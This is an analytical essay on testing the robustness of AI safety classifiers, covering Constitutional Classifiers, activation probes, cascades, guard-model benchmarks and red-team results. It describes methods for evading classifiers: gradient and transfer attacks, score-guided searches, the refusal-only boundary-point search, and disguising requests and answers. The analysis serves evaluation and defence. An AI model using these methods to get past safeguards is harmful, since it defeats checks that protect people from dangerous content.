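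Output classifiers often run while the model is still writing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one to predict after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as the classifier's score passes a threshold, so an attacker has to keep the score below that threshold at every token.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also at Anthropic, added an activation probe. At token t, it computes

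zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ lists the guarded model's internal values from all its layers, and w and b are learned. A high zₜ means the exchange looks harmful. During training, the team averages z over 16 tokens so that one odd token does not trigger a refusal.

Each training exchange has a single label, although a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The team therefore weights each token's loss by the exponential of its averaged score. If two tokens score 3 and −3, the first gets 99.8% of the weight, so scoring a harmless opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's loss.

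The model computes its internal values anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

### Thresholds, false refusals and cascades

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. Lowering the threshold would block more attacks but also more harmless requests. Because a classifier that blocked every request would stop every attack, a robustness figure means little without the rate at which the classifier blocks harmless requests at the same threshold.

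A cascade reduces the compute needed for screening by running a lightweight classifier on every exchange and passing only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average compute was therefore 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of what running the second classifier on everything would require.

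When an input classifier and an output classifier can each block an exchange, an attacker has to get past both. In a cascade, the attacker needs to fool only one classifier, because the second checks only what the first one flags. If the first catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 94%. Developers can set the first classifier's threshold low, because a false alarm there uses some computing time but does not cause a refusal.

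### Getting past the classifier is not enough

In the image experiments, the attack was over once the label changed. An attacker who wants harmful information also needs a usable answer. If a is the model's answer to the altered request x′, the attack succeeds only when

f(x′, a) = allowed and U(a) = 1

where U(a) = 1 means that the answer contains the harmful information the attacker wanted.

Many prompts that might fool a classifier don't get a sufficiently detailed harmful answer from the model. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts that people had written to attack their system on a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% produced such an answer. The team thinks the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

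Disguising a request can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a type that had evaded earlier classifiers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

A model can look safe because it fails to understand a request that an attack has rewritten. *SoK* (2025) found that open models answered the original harmful request but gave no harmful answer to the rewritten one in 20.3% of cases, compared with 4.2% for models that users can reach only through a company's service. An evaluator who counted only harmful answers to the rewritten requests would mistake these failures for robustness.

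### Published weights

Anyone can download a published safety classifier, usually called a guard model, and compute its gradients. The white-box tests from earlier sections then apply, with the margin loss in place of DLR because there are only two classes. Searches over tokens are still much less reliable than searches over pixels.

If a gradient attack finds a request that passes the guard and gets a useful harmful answer, services that rely on the same guard and model probably share the weakness. An attacker could find it without querying the service. If the attack fails, the evaluator knows only that this search found nothing. It is then worth running a gradient-free search and checking that the gradient attack can solve problems with known solutions.

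Guard models that also accept images are vulnerable to ordinary pixel attacks. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used small image perturbations to make four open guard models reject harmless requests, with success rates of 78% to 84%.

Most comparisons of guard models use fixed prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%. It correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts Young wrote for the study. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap in accuracy between the two sets, at 6.5 percentage points.

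Young suggests that some guards were trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many of them presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. According to the study's totals, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that allowed everything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

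This difference cannot explain Qwen3Guard's result, however. To score 91.0% on the public prompts, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful ones, even if it got every harmless one right. On the new set, it caught at most 36% of the harmful prompts, so detection fell by at least 49 points. The 36% figure is based on only 135 harmful prompts.

Young's test shows that a guard's score on public prompts can badly overstate how well it handles new ones. But nobody adapted the prompts to a particular guard, and Young did not use gradients, although the weights of all ten guards were available. An attacker who did either might do considerably better.

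### Secret weights and a similar public model

When the weights are secret, an attacker can compute adversarial examples on a similar model and try them on the real one. If no similar model exists, the attacker can train a substitute on the real system's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did with image classifiers. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that substitutes built this way could imitate the screening of three commercial AI systems.

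A model trained to imitate a classifier may match it on ordinary prompts but make different mistakes, so the evaluator has to test the attack on the real system.

If a request developed on a substitute also gets past the real system's classifier and produces a useful harmful answer, the real system is vulnerable, regardless of its gradients. A failed transfer is only weak evidence of robustness, as it is for image classifiers. Success on the substitute alone shows only that an attack on the real system is worth trying.

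The developer can attack the classifier using its real weights, so no substitute model is needed. If the developer's gradient attack succeeds, the classifier has a weakness that someone who stole the weights could exploit, but the result does not show how easily an outsider could find it. If a strong white-box search fails, and checks show that the search method works properly, that is also some evidence of robustness to weaker attackers.

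### Visible scores

Some classifiers return a score along with their decision. An attacker can then try changes to the text and keep those that improve the score, much as Square Attack does with images. Gradient masking does not prevent this, because the attacker never uses the gradient.

*FlipJev* (2026) tests attacks on a model that answers yes-or-no questions about emails. Two searches guided by the model's probabilities each changed its answer on one of three emails, while random changes made without this feedback never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 0.07. The test did not involve harmful requests, and three emails are too few to estimate a success rate.

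A developer's gradient attack can show that a weakness exists, while an outsider's score-guided search shows how many queries it takes to find one. If the search succeeds where the gradient attack finds nothing, the gradient attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues listed this outcome as one of five warning signs.

Hiding the scores makes the search harder but does not correct any of the classifier's mistakes.

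### Only "allowed" or "blocked"

Many hosted services reveal only whether they have blocked a request. They can also monitor users and close the accounts of those who trigger too many blocks. Outsiders cannot run a gradient attack on these services' classifiers, so most published tests rely on red teaming, in which people attack a system with the developer's permission.

Both papers on Constitutional Classifiers focus on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that these matter most because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. In their example, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps has only a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten.

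Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his weblog that a jailbreak would still reveal a worrying gap even if it worked on only some of the questions. The same calculation supports his objection, since it gives an attacker who needs help with only two steps a 36% chance of success. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

The constitution in the name is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to generate example requests and answers from this list, then translated and paraphrased them and applied known jailbreak styles. They trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results and on ordinary harmless text. In the version that people attacked, both classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the model they guarded.

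The team invited 405 people to attack this system, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The team described the system's architecture to the participants, told them which of their submitted answers had passed, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

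None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as the model without safeguards, no report answered more than five. They say the most successful attackers mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so these counts may overstate what the attackers obtained.

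The first system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable in practice. Anthropic then built a cheaper version to screen requests about chemical weapons, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested it automatically. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

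That increase is about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested and was not statistically significant. The more important limitation is that the thousands of hours of human testing were done on one system, while the low refusal rate was measured on another.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a public test of classifiers that screen for chemical weapons content. In one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Participants in the earlier programme had not found a universal jailbreak after a similar amount of work, although the questions were different.

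### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing showed that attackers could get past separate input and output classifiers by making the request and the answer each look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier and then looked for ways to reduce its cost. Their final system runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It bases its final decision on a weighted average of the two scores:

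z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The cost column covers only the classifiers and shows their cost as a percentage of the older design's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
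|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Costs have clearly fallen by a large amount. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system costs about 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, based on a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the team's own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the final system.

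The evidence on robustness is weaker than the ranking suggests. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none of them got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But they found only one high-risk vulnerability, so the rate of such vulnerabilities is very uncertain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the older design, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 of them on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as robust as the exchange classifier, they would reveal one or none nearly half the time.

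These calculations treat queries as independent, but people refine the same attack over many attempts. The team also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

The result also depends on who carries out the attack. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

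Neither the 2026 paper nor the main text of the 2025 paper reports a white-box gradient attack on the classifiers. Such an attack would be especially informative for the probe, which Cunningham and colleagues tested by itself on a fixed set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges that nobody could adapt to it. The best version missed about 1.4% of attacks.

Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. That may be true of attackers who can only submit text. But Zimmermann and colleagues broke a detector that had seemed robust with an attack that imitated the internal features of a normal image. A white-box search over embeddings, and then over real tokens, would test whether the probe has the same weakness.

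### An automated search that sees only refusals

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the classifier blocked each input. The institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used the attack against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute graded the models' answers by how many specific technical details they contained.

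| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score on harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | About $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with extra prompting |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | About $210 | 75.6% |

The attack worked on harmful questions that the search had not used. It targeted only the classifiers, and the institute used a separate, human-written jailbreak to get past the main model's own refusals.

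Developers can use this result to check a white-box test. The attack found inputs that fool these classifiers, so if a gradient attack on the same versions finds none, it must have missed them, and its failure is not evidence of robustness.

The low price doesn't include most of the work. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The institute also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to close.

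### Whether secret weights count as protection

Some argue that withholding gradients does not make a classifier robust. The adversarial inputs still exist, and attackers can find some of them through transfer attacks or repeated queries. If the weights leak, attackers can also search offline for as long as they like. An Anthropic risk report lists model weight security as a protection alongside classifiers, monitoring and access controls.

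This side can appeal to the principle, which Carlini and colleagues follow, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defender might reply that the principle allows secret keys, and that weights resemble a key. But replacing stolen weights gives less protection than replacing a stolen key, because a retrained classifier may repeat many of its predecessor's mistakes, while a new cryptographic key is unrelated to the old one.

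Others argue that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable if it makes attacks too slow, expensive or conspicuous for the people it is meant to stop. Anthropic points out that participants in its public demo got quick feedback from an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker would have to find out whether the instructions worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week-long demo, but in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and update the classifiers.

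In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Even so, the institute's testers eventually broke every system they tried.

The automated attack is evidence for both sides. It succeeded without weights, gradients or scores, so keeping all three secret did not protect the classifiers. But it took 660,000 queries. If the service had blocked half of them and closed each account after 50 blocks, the attacker would have needed 6,600 accounts. The institute says that repeated blocks would probably get an ordinary account banned, and it recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

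Patching may help less than monitoring, because a developer can block the text that an attack has found, but the attacker can run the search again. The institute therefore doubts that better classifiers alone will stop its method. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed countermeasures to it.

The second side's case depends on measurements that are mostly missing. The public demo kept the classifiers fixed, and the automated attack ran on exempt accounts, so neither shows how much monitoring, account closure and patching slow an attacker. A fair test would keep all three in place and record how far the attack gets. This test would not cover an attacker who has stolen the weights, but developers can test that case themselves without publishing anything.

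### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that company staff and outsiders red-teamed the cybersecurity safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it, so a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

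Claude Opus 5's safety classifiers triggered in 5% of cases on one benchmark, down from 42%, with little change in measures of adversarial robustness, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That would be a large gain in usability, but its value depends on how strong the attacks used to measure robustness were.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to GPT-5.6's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures measure the models' own refusals, not the classifiers' performance. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI also reports internal and external jailbreak testing, repeat tests of known jailbreaks, which show whether earlier fixes still work, and new rounds of automated red teaming, which can find new weaknesses.

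None of these descriptions mentions an attack that uses a classifier's gradients. Automated red teaming could include one, but the descriptions contain no white-box results for outsiders to assess.

### What each test can establish

| What the attacker can access | Informative test | Permissible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | White-box token search with the margin loss, checked on problems with known solutions and against gradient-free search | Success with a useful harmful answer proves a weakness that anyone can look for offline. Failure shows only that these searches found nothing with the effort spent. |
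| Secret weights, similar public model | Transfer to the real system from a public model or a trained substitute | Success proves that the real system is vulnerable. Failure says little, because the two models may make different mistakes. |
| Secret weights that may leak | White-box search by the developer, with the same checks as for published weights | Success shows what a thief could exploit, but not what an outsider would have to spend. Failure is some evidence against weaker attackers too, if the checks show that the search works. |
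| Visible scores | Score-guided search on the real classifier, with a count of queries | Success gives an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. Failure covers only that search and that number of queries. |
| Only "allowed" or "blocked", with monitoring | Human and automated attacks on ordinary accounts, with monitoring, account closure and patching switched on | Success shows that the whole system can fail at a measured cost. Failure supports a claim about attackers with similar skill, time and accounts, but not about anyone who has the weights. |
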